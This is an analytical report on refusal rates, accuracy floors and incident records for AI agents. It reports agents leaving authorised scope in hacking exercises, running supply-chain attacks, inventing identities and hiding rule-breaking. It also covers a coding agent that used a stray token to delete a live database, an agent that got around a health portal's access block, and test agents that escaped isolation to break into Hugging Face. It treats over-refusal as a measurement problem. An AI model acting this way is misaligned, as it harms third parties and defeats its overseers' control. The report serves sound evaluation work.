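| DrugAgent built on GPT-6-Luna | 8.7 | 1.3 | 90.0 |

With GPT-5.2, the refusal rate was a good guide to harm. DrugAgent, a drug discovery system, refused far less often than the model alone and gave harmful answers half the time. With GPT-6-Luna, refusals fell from 46 percent for the model alone to 8.7 percent for the agent, and harmful answers also fell, from four in 150 to two. That drop is too small to mean anything by itself. But a company that looked only at refusals would have concluded that the agent was far more dangerous than the model alone.

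The refusal rates would also mislead a buyer comparing the two models. GPT-5.2 would easily meet a 95 percent minimum refusal rate and GPT-6-Luna would fall far short, although GPT-5.2 gave two harmful answers out of 150 and GPT-6-Luna gave four.

Answers in the "neither" column could be warnings, safe alternatives, incomplete attempts or incorrect chemistry, and the figures don't show which. Some could plausibly be due to incompetence, because DrugAgent also did worse than the underlying model on general science questions in all three comparisons that Lee and colleagues could make. With GPT-5.2, for instance, the agent's accuracy was 28 percent and the model's was 62 percent. If the agent did no harm because it couldn't do the chemistry, a better model might remove that protection. The judges' verdicts are also uncertain, and Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the harmful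 answers were correct.

Ma and colleagues found the same problem among tasks counted as refused. Several models lost track of what they were doing in the longest harmful tasks, and these failures looked like refusals. That was the only reason the models seemed to refuse more of the longest tasks than of the short ones. Better planning can make such an agent less safe, even if its safety training doesn't change.

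When an agent refuses also matters. In the same tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct had similar refusal rates in the realistic setting, 78 and 74 percent, but GPT-5 carried out on average about 14 percent of the harmful steps across the tasks, compared with 24 percent for the Qwen model. About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started using tools, when an agent may already have done part of the damage, but it tended to stop in time. The Qwen model nearly always refused at the outset, and little held it back once it had accepted a task.

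In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, the harmful-answer rate depended heavily on the software around the model. The rate was 1.3 percent for GPT-5.2 alone and ranged from 0.7 to 50 percent across the five agents built on it. A company that builds an agent on a bought model therefore can't rely on the developer's safety figures.

### When refusing may be the wrong answer

Refusal rates are even harder to interpret in security work, because the same action can be a crime or a paid service. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for weaknesses in websites. They ran each of 20 challenges five times and had AI judges decide whether the agent refused.

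In the first version, the target was a harmless dummy server with a real-looking address. In the second, it was the real website of an organisation in government, health care, power or transport, into which the researchers had inserted their own vulnerable pages. A good agent would presumably help with the first and be much more careful with the second, but most agents did the opposite.

| Model | Refused with the dummy server (percent) | Refused with the realistic target (percent) |
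|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 5 or less |

Six of the eight models refused at most 5 percent of the realistic tasks. The instructions for those tasks described an agreed test with a defined scope. When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they had gone ahead, the answers often cited that description.

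Whether the agents should have refused is debatable. Jones and colleagues argue that agents should never help attack critical services such as hospitals and power grids, because an agent can't verify that the user has permission and a mistake could kill people. But hospitals hire people to test their defences. Refusing would deprive those testers of a useful tool, while a criminal could switch to a model that complies. Jones and colleagues concede that experts disagree about what agents should refuse, and they offer their categories as a starting point.

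If refusal was the right response, GPT-5.2 did best, refusing 62 percent of realistic tasks. But this is weak evidence of good judgement, because it also refused every task involving a dummy server. It had first looked at the target and recognised a live website in only 13 of its 62 refusals of realistic tasks. Across all eight models, only 18 of 800 runs combined such a check with a refusal. GPT-5.2 seems to have reacted mostly to the wording of the request, which in this test happened to produce the answer the researchers wanted.

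A company that uses an agent to test its own systems can avoid having to decide which requests are forbidden by giving the agent a tool that connects only to approved targets. It can then measure whether a connection to any other target ever succeeds. If permission is stated only in the user's request, the company has to decide which requests are forbidden before it can interpret a refusal rate.

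### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent can accept a legitimate task and then do something forbidden to finish it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees this in its hacking exercises, where an agent has to find a hidden code inside a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes left the permitted area or broke an explicit rule to get the code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates are probably higher. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to break the rules.

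Models didn't reliably admit to breaking the rules, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent afterwards can't replace checking what it did.

In July 2026, some agents in a simulated exercise took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models and records 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against hacking. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

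Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions and was responsible for 9 of the 10 runs that included one. It took part in 43 runs, so it went out of bounds in about 21 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, or 3 percent, and the other five models never did in their 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one agent during a single long effort.

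The set-up also contributed. Some instructions contained a mistake that made the task appear impossible by permitted means. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the open internet. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. This is a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as the rate for ordinary products. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information to solve the task properly, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than the others.

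AISI then tested OpenAI's models in a simulation, before the public release of GPT-6 Astra and again with the cyber classifiers off. It counted supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software the real target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

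After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. In many runs it had first asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The refund shop could make the same mistake by letting its agent send difficult cases to an unattended inbox with a friendly automatic reply. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and changed its behaviour.

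OpenAI's own figures reverse the order of the two models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol out of scope (percent) | GPT-6 Astra out of scope (percent) |
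|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of whether the model goes beyond the authorised target | 48 | 0 |
| AISI's simulation, counting completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3 | 29.2 |

Both results can be correct. Astra may stay within a clearly named target in most situations and still take a forbidden route when the exercise offers a tempting one. It would pass a checklist item such as "stays within scope in 100 percent of tests" on the first test and fail it on the second, so the item needs to name the test.

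Some tests of later models measure capability but not restraint. AISI's exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), also had safeguards disabled. The model took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference shows how quickly a company can lose whatever safety it got from an agent's lack of skill. Attacking the network was the assigned task, so the result doesn't show whether the model would refuse or leave its scope.

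### Narrow red lines with added safeguards

A defender of the 100 percent rule can object that most of these tests are too broad and too harsh. They average over many kinds of harm, while a company's red line may cover one action, such as sending money to the wrong card. Several also examine models without the protections that customers get, which can include filters, monitoring and locked tools. On this view, the whole system's violation rate could be very close to zero even if the model alone fails 2 or 20 percent of the time.

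The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If the model attempts a violation on a share *v* of requests and the safeguards miss a share *m* of those attempts, the system's violation rate is *v* × *m*. To bring the rate below 0.1 percent, the safeguards must catch more than 95 percent of attempts if the model starts at 2 percent, and about 99.7 percent if it starts at the 29.2 percent AISI found for Astra. The company has to measure *m* on attempts this model actually makes, because a request that confuses the model may also confuse a filter built on similar technology.

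Two results offer some support. OpenAI's zero for Astra came from a fairly narrow test of whether the model goes beyond an authorised target. Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking exercise, apparently because of a policy filter. But practice exercises are largely work that Jones and colleagues think agents should always help with, so some of those refusals may have been to legitimate users. Added safeguards can lower the violation rate and still leave the company with the same trade-off between preventing violations and helping legitimate users.

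AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks it saw on Astra. But AISI's 29.2 percent figure comes from runs without the classifiers, so it doesn't measure how many attempts would have got through with them on. Astra also has no single refusal rate, because OpenAI trained it to refuse more widely with users flagged as high-risk, which might limit the effect on ordinary users.

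Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and monitoring of tool use among OpenAI's other precautions. AISI warns that both could become less reliable as models improve, and OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

Deliberate attacks make refusals less reliable. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system tested could still be bypassed, although the time needed to find a general way to do so had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

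The reply is therefore strongest for rules that a program can enforce, such as the shop's ban on refunds to a different card. To find out whether a filter can do as well, a company would have to test the same forbidden requests with the filter on and off, then do the same with similar but legitimate requests. None of these studies reports such a comparison for a single narrow red line.

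## How accuracy floors compare with measured agent accuracy

Most refund cases are not close to a red line. For those cases, the shop's checklist sets an accuracy floor, and a floor of 95 percent allows up to 50 wrong outcomes in every 1,000. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated retail work that included refunds, and the best model got 82 percent of attempts right. A 95 percent floor would rule out every model in the study if the shop tested with tasks that hard, but most might pass if the tasks were easy enough.

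### Accuracy and task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studies how accuracy falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time skilled people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

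Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam puts its 80 percent horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 50 percent figure is only a lower limit because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for these figures.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

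METR publishes no horizon for 99 percent success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5. The remaining rows of this table are rough estimates from extending that curve, and they show how far METR's data are from the floors in checklists.

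| Success rate | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 tasks | Task length for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 200 | 70 minutes |
| 90 percent | 100 | 18 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 95 percent | 50 | 5 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99 percent | 10 | 19 seconds (extrapolated) |
| 99.9 percent | 1 | Less than half a second (extrapolated) |

The half-second figure in the last row is too short for useful work, which is a sign that the curve doesn't apply there. Even the 80 percent figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 27 to 170 minutes.

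In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This is a problem for the 90 and 95 percent rows in particular, because a company that splits a half-hour job into short pieces to reach its floor may find each piece nearly as hard for the agent as the whole job.

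An agent's accuracy depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, success was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing certain kinds of code. These rates are far below what a reader might expect from METR's horizons. One likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work often depends on things that nobody has written down. The shop therefore can't base its accuracy floor for refunds on a 16-hour horizon in software.

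### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete about 36 percent of 20-step tasks ($0.95^{20}$). To complete 95 percent of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time. So a vendor's claim of "95 percent accuracy" could describe an agent that completes 95 percent of its 20-step tasks or one that completes only 36 percent, depending on whether the claim refers to whole tasks or steps.

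The 36 percent figure is too low for an agent that repairs its mistakes. If it repairs 80 percent of them, only 1 percent of steps remain wrong and it completes about 82 percent of the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

An agent can recover only from a mistake it can see and undo. If the refund agent mistypes an order number, the lookup fails and it can try again. But if it pays the wrong amount, the tool reports success and the agent can't get the money back. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, most of the small model's failures were silent in this way.

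Agents often don't recover even when there is a warning. When Li and colleagues sorted the failures in their business tasks by type, they found that on average about 80 percent involved an agent failing to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 96 percent for Claude Opus 5, the best model overall. Better handling of tool errors might therefore raise accuracy more than better knowledge of the refund rules would.

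The independence assumption also fails when mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent does every step correctly in 19 of 20 tasks and every step wrongly in the other one. It gets 95 percent of steps right and completes 95 percent of tasks, not the 36 percent that independence would predict for 20-step tasks. Counting steps is also a poor substitute for testing the agent on the actual work. In the study by Li and colleagues, retail and car-insurance tasks needed similar numbers of actions (4.4 and 4.7 on average), but average success was 59 percent in retail and 33 percent in insurance.

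### The same task, 20 times

Average accuracy measures success on single attempts. To measure repeated success, researchers use pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. If every task had the same success rate *p* and attempts were independent, pass^k would equal $p^k$, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real results often deviate from this.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, and support for staff at a bank and a consultancy. A simulated customer gave the agent information when asked, and programs checked the final state of the databases. The table gives results for three of the models, in percent.

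| Model | Retail, single attempt | Weakest area, single attempt | All areas, single attempt | All areas, all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2 | 41.4 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0 | 45.7 | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks. It would almost never do that if it had the same 66.5 percent chance on every task, so it must handle some tasks very dependably and others badly. METR found a similar split for GPT-5 on tasks near that model's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

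*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. Qwen3.8-27B solved 11 percent of the business tasks consistently, 78 percent inconsistently and 11 percent never. Because it solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once, a demonstration of almost any of them could make it look capable.

An agent with clustered failures is easier for the shop to manage. If it always fails on orders with two discount codes, the shop can send those orders to staff, which it couldn't do if the failures were random. But consistent failure is unfair to customers with those orders, because trying again won't help. The shop should look at both measures, and a floor for repeated success has to specify *k*, because an agent's score can't improve as *k* rises.

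Newer models have improved less in consistency than in accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models from 2024 to 2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of airline customer service. They scored consistency on a task with success rate *p* as $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts scores 0.04. Small models often scored as well as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

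Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases. The airline results improved moderately, so progress may be faster in structured work such as refunds than in open-ended research.

Agents remain very unreliable at some kinds of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best agent got all three right on 11 percent of the tasks.

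*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, reports that many published scores rest on a single run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating runs, setting minimum results beforehand, and reporting each measure separately. Separate reporting matters because an average over all aspects of the agent's behaviour could hide wrong charges and refunds, which were the most common rule violations in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

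### When the answer key is wrong

An accuracy floor can't be more precise than the test used to measure accuracy. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in that coding benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those audited. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected many solutions that worked.

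OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. If all of them rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. A model could then reach a 95 percent floor only by guessing what the faulty tests required, or by having seen the answers in training.

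OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. If those tasks also reject correct work, an agent can honestly score at most about 70 percent, which is below even an 80 percent floor. Customer-service tests contain faulty tasks too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their benchmark because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy rose considerably without the faulty tasks.

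Errors in an answer key can make correct work count as wrong, which lowers scores just as a grader's wrong flags do. If 3 percent of the key has such errors, an agent that is right 98 percent of the time scores about 95 percent. Even a perfect agent would fail a 99.9 percent floor if more than one answer in 1,000 in the key were wrong.

The shop should have two people independently decide the right outcome of each test case before running the agent on it. Staff should then recheck a sample of the passes as well as the failures, because if they look for errors in the answer key only where the agent failed, their corrections can raise the score but never lower it.

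### A break-even floor for the refund agent

No benchmark can measure how many mistakes the shop can make and still break even. The earlier break-even formula used one average cost per mistake. A better version separates wrong payments from wrongful rejections and counts only mistakes that nobody catches in time. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Wrong payment | Wrongful rejection |
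|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which staff make this mistake | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| Cost when staff make it | 30 euros | 10 euros |
| Share of the agent's mistakes | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Cost when the agent makes it | 40 euros | 10 euros |
| Share of the agent's mistakes that review catches | 60 percent | 20 percent |

Fraud makes the agent's wrong payments more expensive. Review catches fewer wrongful rejections because staff check outgoing payments more closely than refusals.

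Staff mistakes cost 60 cents per case, 30 cents from wrong payments and 30 cents from wrongful rejections. After review, a wrong payment by the agent costs 16 euros on average and a wrongful rejection costs 8, so an average mistake costs 12 euros. If review costs 12 cents per case, the agent's mistakes can cost up to 48 cents per case before the total exceeds the cost of staff mistakes. The agent can therefore get up to 4 percent of cases wrong, which puts the accuracy floor at 96 percent.

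In general, let *H* be the cost of staff mistakes per case and *R* the cost of review per case. For each type of mistake *i*, let $m_i$ be its share of the agent's mistakes, $r_i$ the share that review catches and $c_i$ the cost of one that gets through. The highest acceptable error rate is

$$e = \frac{H - R}{\sum_i m_i(1-r_i)c_i}$$

Without review, an average mistake would cost 25 euros and the floor would rise to 97.6 percent. This calculation illustrates Rabanser and colleagues' point that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

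The shop could also replace the single floor with a limit on expected cost. A budget of 48 cents allows wrong payments in 3 percent of cases if there are no wrongful rejections, or wrongful rejections in 6 percent if there are no wrong payments. An agent with 96 percent accuracy would pass the floor but exceed the budget if all its mistakes were wrong payments.

To compare error rates fairly, the shop has to give staff and the agent the same cases and grade them the same way. Old records would understate staff errors, since many wrongly rejected customers never complain. A pilot with small refunds can show what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. The shop can also plant mistakes to measure how many reviewers catch, although reviewers may become less attentive when the agent is usually right. Because a test score is only an estimate, the agent needs to score well above 96 before the shop can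 be confident that it meets the floor.

The biggest choice is whether to count saved wages, which measurement can't settle. Suppose the agent saves 2 euros in wages per case. If the shop counts that saving, the agent can get almost 21 percent of cases wrong before it costs more than the staff, so the floor falls to about 79 percent. On the retail tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 would pass that floor, but no model would pass the 96 percent floor. A shop that chooses the 79 percent floor uses saved wages to pay for mistakes, and customers bear part of the harm.

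### Staff as the baseline

The argument for comparing an agent with people is that people are usually the alternative. If staff get 96 percent of cases right, a floor of 99.9 percent would keep out an agent that makes half as many mistakes as they do, which would leave customers worse off.

However, using a human baseline means accepting the staff's existing faults. In the invented example, staff mostly err by rejecting honest claims. Suppose each wrongly rejected customer loses 40 euros and the shop starts counting that loss as its own. Staff mistakes now cost 1.80 euros per case, and the break-even floor drops from 96 to 94 percent. The standard becomes more lenient because the agent is being compared with staff who do badly on those cases. A separate limit on wrongful rejections, set without reference to the staff's record, would avoid this.

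Average error rates also don't measure how mistakes spread. An agent that misreads the returns policy can get every similar case wrong on the same day, whereas an employee who misreads it gets her own cases wrong until a colleague notices. The agent's worst week could therefore be far worse than the employee's, even if their average error rates are equal. Matching the staff's accuracy is enough only if the shop can detect a run of mistakes and stop the agent quickly.

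It also matters which people the shop uses for comparison. The accuracy of its most experienced employee and that of a trainee could easily differ by more than the gap between a 95 percent floor and a 98 percent one. METR's time horizons depend on a similar choice. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but little background on the particular task, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. METR calculates most human times from successful attempts only, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons also compare agents with how long people take, not with how often they make mistakes.

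Staff aren't always the realistic alternative to an agent, either. At three in the morning, the customer may otherwise have to wait until nine, so a fairly accurate agent that passes doubtful cases to the day shift could be an improvement. For a plain return within 30 days, the alternative may be a short program that checks the date and price and is almost never wrong. An agent that was only as accurate as the staff on those returns would be worse than the program.

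## What the records of deployed agents show

Comparing an agent with staff or a simple program helps a shop choose a threshold, but the shop also needs to know whether agents that pass a checklist cause fewer failures in use. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of certified agents with uncertified ones, or of scores before release with incidents afterwards. Two broad studies of deployed agents cover how teams test and what developers publish, but neither makes either comparison. Usage data and incident reports give some detail about how agents fail, but not how often.

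### How teams test the agents they run

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They kept 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. The interviewed teams' agents did work such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians and sorting software faults for engineers.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected results. Instead, they compared versions on live users, gathered feedback and watched the agent in use. An accuracy floor of 95 percent has no clear meaning for such a team, because it has no agreed set of tasks on which to measure accuracy. Of the five teams that built a benchmark set, four assembled it from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

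In the survey, 74 percent of respondents relied on people to check the agent's output, 52 percent used AI graders, and some did both. Only 31 people answered that question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be from about 57 to 86 percent.

The teams also restricted what their agents could do. About two thirds of the deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. One agent could write a bug report but not change the system it was reporting on. If agents like these rarely do damage, the reason may be the restrictions rather than the tests. Some teams would also struggle to match scores with outcomes, because they learn the outcomes late. The insurance team learned of certain mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

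Pan and colleagues started with teams they knew and looked for agents that had reached real users, mostly at companies in the Americas. The study leaves out agents that failed before launch, so it can't show which kinds of testing separate good agents from bad ones. The answers are the teams' own accounts, from April to November 2025. They are good evidence of how some capable teams work, but not of how common each practice is.

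### What developers publish

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found limited information about safety.

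Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests of their own, so the index can miss thorough testing that a company didn't publish. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but got substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index therefore measures what a buyer can find out, which matters to the refund shop, but not how safe the agents are.

Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. They include two of the four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT and Claude Code) and six of the other 26. The rate was about twice as high for agents with system cards, but fame is a likelier explanation than publishing safety tests, because famous products attract more attackers and researchers. With only four agents in one group, the difference could also easily be chance. Claude Code had public information in all eight of the index's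 safety categories and Manus in only one, yet both had incidents or reported concerns.

Comparing agents by company certificates wouldn't work much better. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, so there are few uncertified agents to compare with. Most of the certificates also cover a company's security or management.

### Approvals and irreversible actions

Developers have usage data that outside researchers can't see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, about 80 percent of tool calls through the API had some kind of safeguard, 73 percent had a human in the loop, and 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

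The last figure is a share of calls, not of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. But the rate probably varies by agent. A refund agent pays out money all day, while a research assistant may never do anything irreversible, so the shop can learn almost nothing about its own agent from the average.

A human in the loop may also pay little attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. That could be because 93 percent of the requests were fine, or because users had got used to clicking yes. Planting some requests that users ought to reject would help show which explanation is right. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic's automatic check for dangerous actions misses 17 percent of them, so replacing the human with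 software would still let some dangerous actions through.

About 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and the share rose as users gained experience, according to learn-anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that human interventions among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can supervise less and still get better results. But this is a before-and-after comparison inside one company, and the models, the users and perhaps the tasks changed in those months. An agent can also do damage while completing a task successfully.

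### A deleted database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms and was using the agent in its ordinary business. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for trying out changes, when its credentials didn't match. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume.

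Crane's company had made the token for managing web domains, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Railway's system required no confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. Crane blamed this set-up more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). He has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but under the conditions he describes, almost any mistake with that token would have been dangerous.

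According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, one of the agent's written rules, which it quoted afterwards, banned destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, although the rule was obviously meant to prevent that kind of damage. A tester who built cases from the wording might have tried twenty destructive git commands, seen the agent decline them all, and recorded 100 percent compliance.

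Railway apparently had tests too. Its chief executive replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this."

### A blocked health portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) attributes the date to the prime minister and describes the system as a research model. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that when the portal denied the agent access, the agent found a way around the restriction. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

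Nobody stopped the access at the time. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in a message to a general inbox. The government's systems had also missed it, and the investigation will look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra.

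### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

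OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found flaws in an internal service for software packages and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They were mostly looking for solutions to their test.

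Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. The package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. An alert uncovered the intrusion on 19 July, six days after it had ended.

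OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its monitoring. At the time of the incident, the monitors weren't running on these tests.

### What a refusal threshold would have caught

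Nobody asked for what went wrong in any of the three cases, so the agents had no forbidden request to refuse. Crane wanted routine work done, OpenAI wanted answers about health spending, and the ExploitGym task was to attack the assigned software. An agent could have refused 100 percent of the requests on a forbidden list and still done what these agents did.

| | PocketOS | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
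|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the agent | Deployed product | In training or evaluation | Under test, with reduced safeguards |
| Where it should have stopped | At the credential error | At the denial of access | At the edge of the assigned task |
| Excessive permissions | A domain token with full powers | Not established | Shared credentials for the package service |
| Faulty isolation | One token reached both staging and live data | The portal's block could be avoided | The test environment let agents reach the internet |
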